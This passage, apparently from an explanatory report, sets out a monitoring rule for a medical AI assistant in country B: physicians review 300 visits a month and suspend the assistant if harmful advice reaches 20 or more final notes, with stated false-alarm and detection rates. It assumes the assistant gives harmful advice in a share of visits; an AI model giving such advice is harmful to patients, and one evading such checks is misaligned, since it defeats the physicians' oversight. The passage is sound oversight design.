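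In country B, physicians could review 300 randomly chosen visits each month, and the company could agree to suspend the assistant if harmful advice reached the final notes in 20 or more of them. If the true rate were 4.6%, as in country A, this rule would suspend the assistant needlessly in about 6% of months. If the rate had risen to 8.0%, where the benefit disappears, the rule would correctly suspend it in about 83% of months. A lower limit would detect a raised rate more often but also cause more needless suspensions. The company needs physicians in country B who have time for these reviews and the authority to stop the system.
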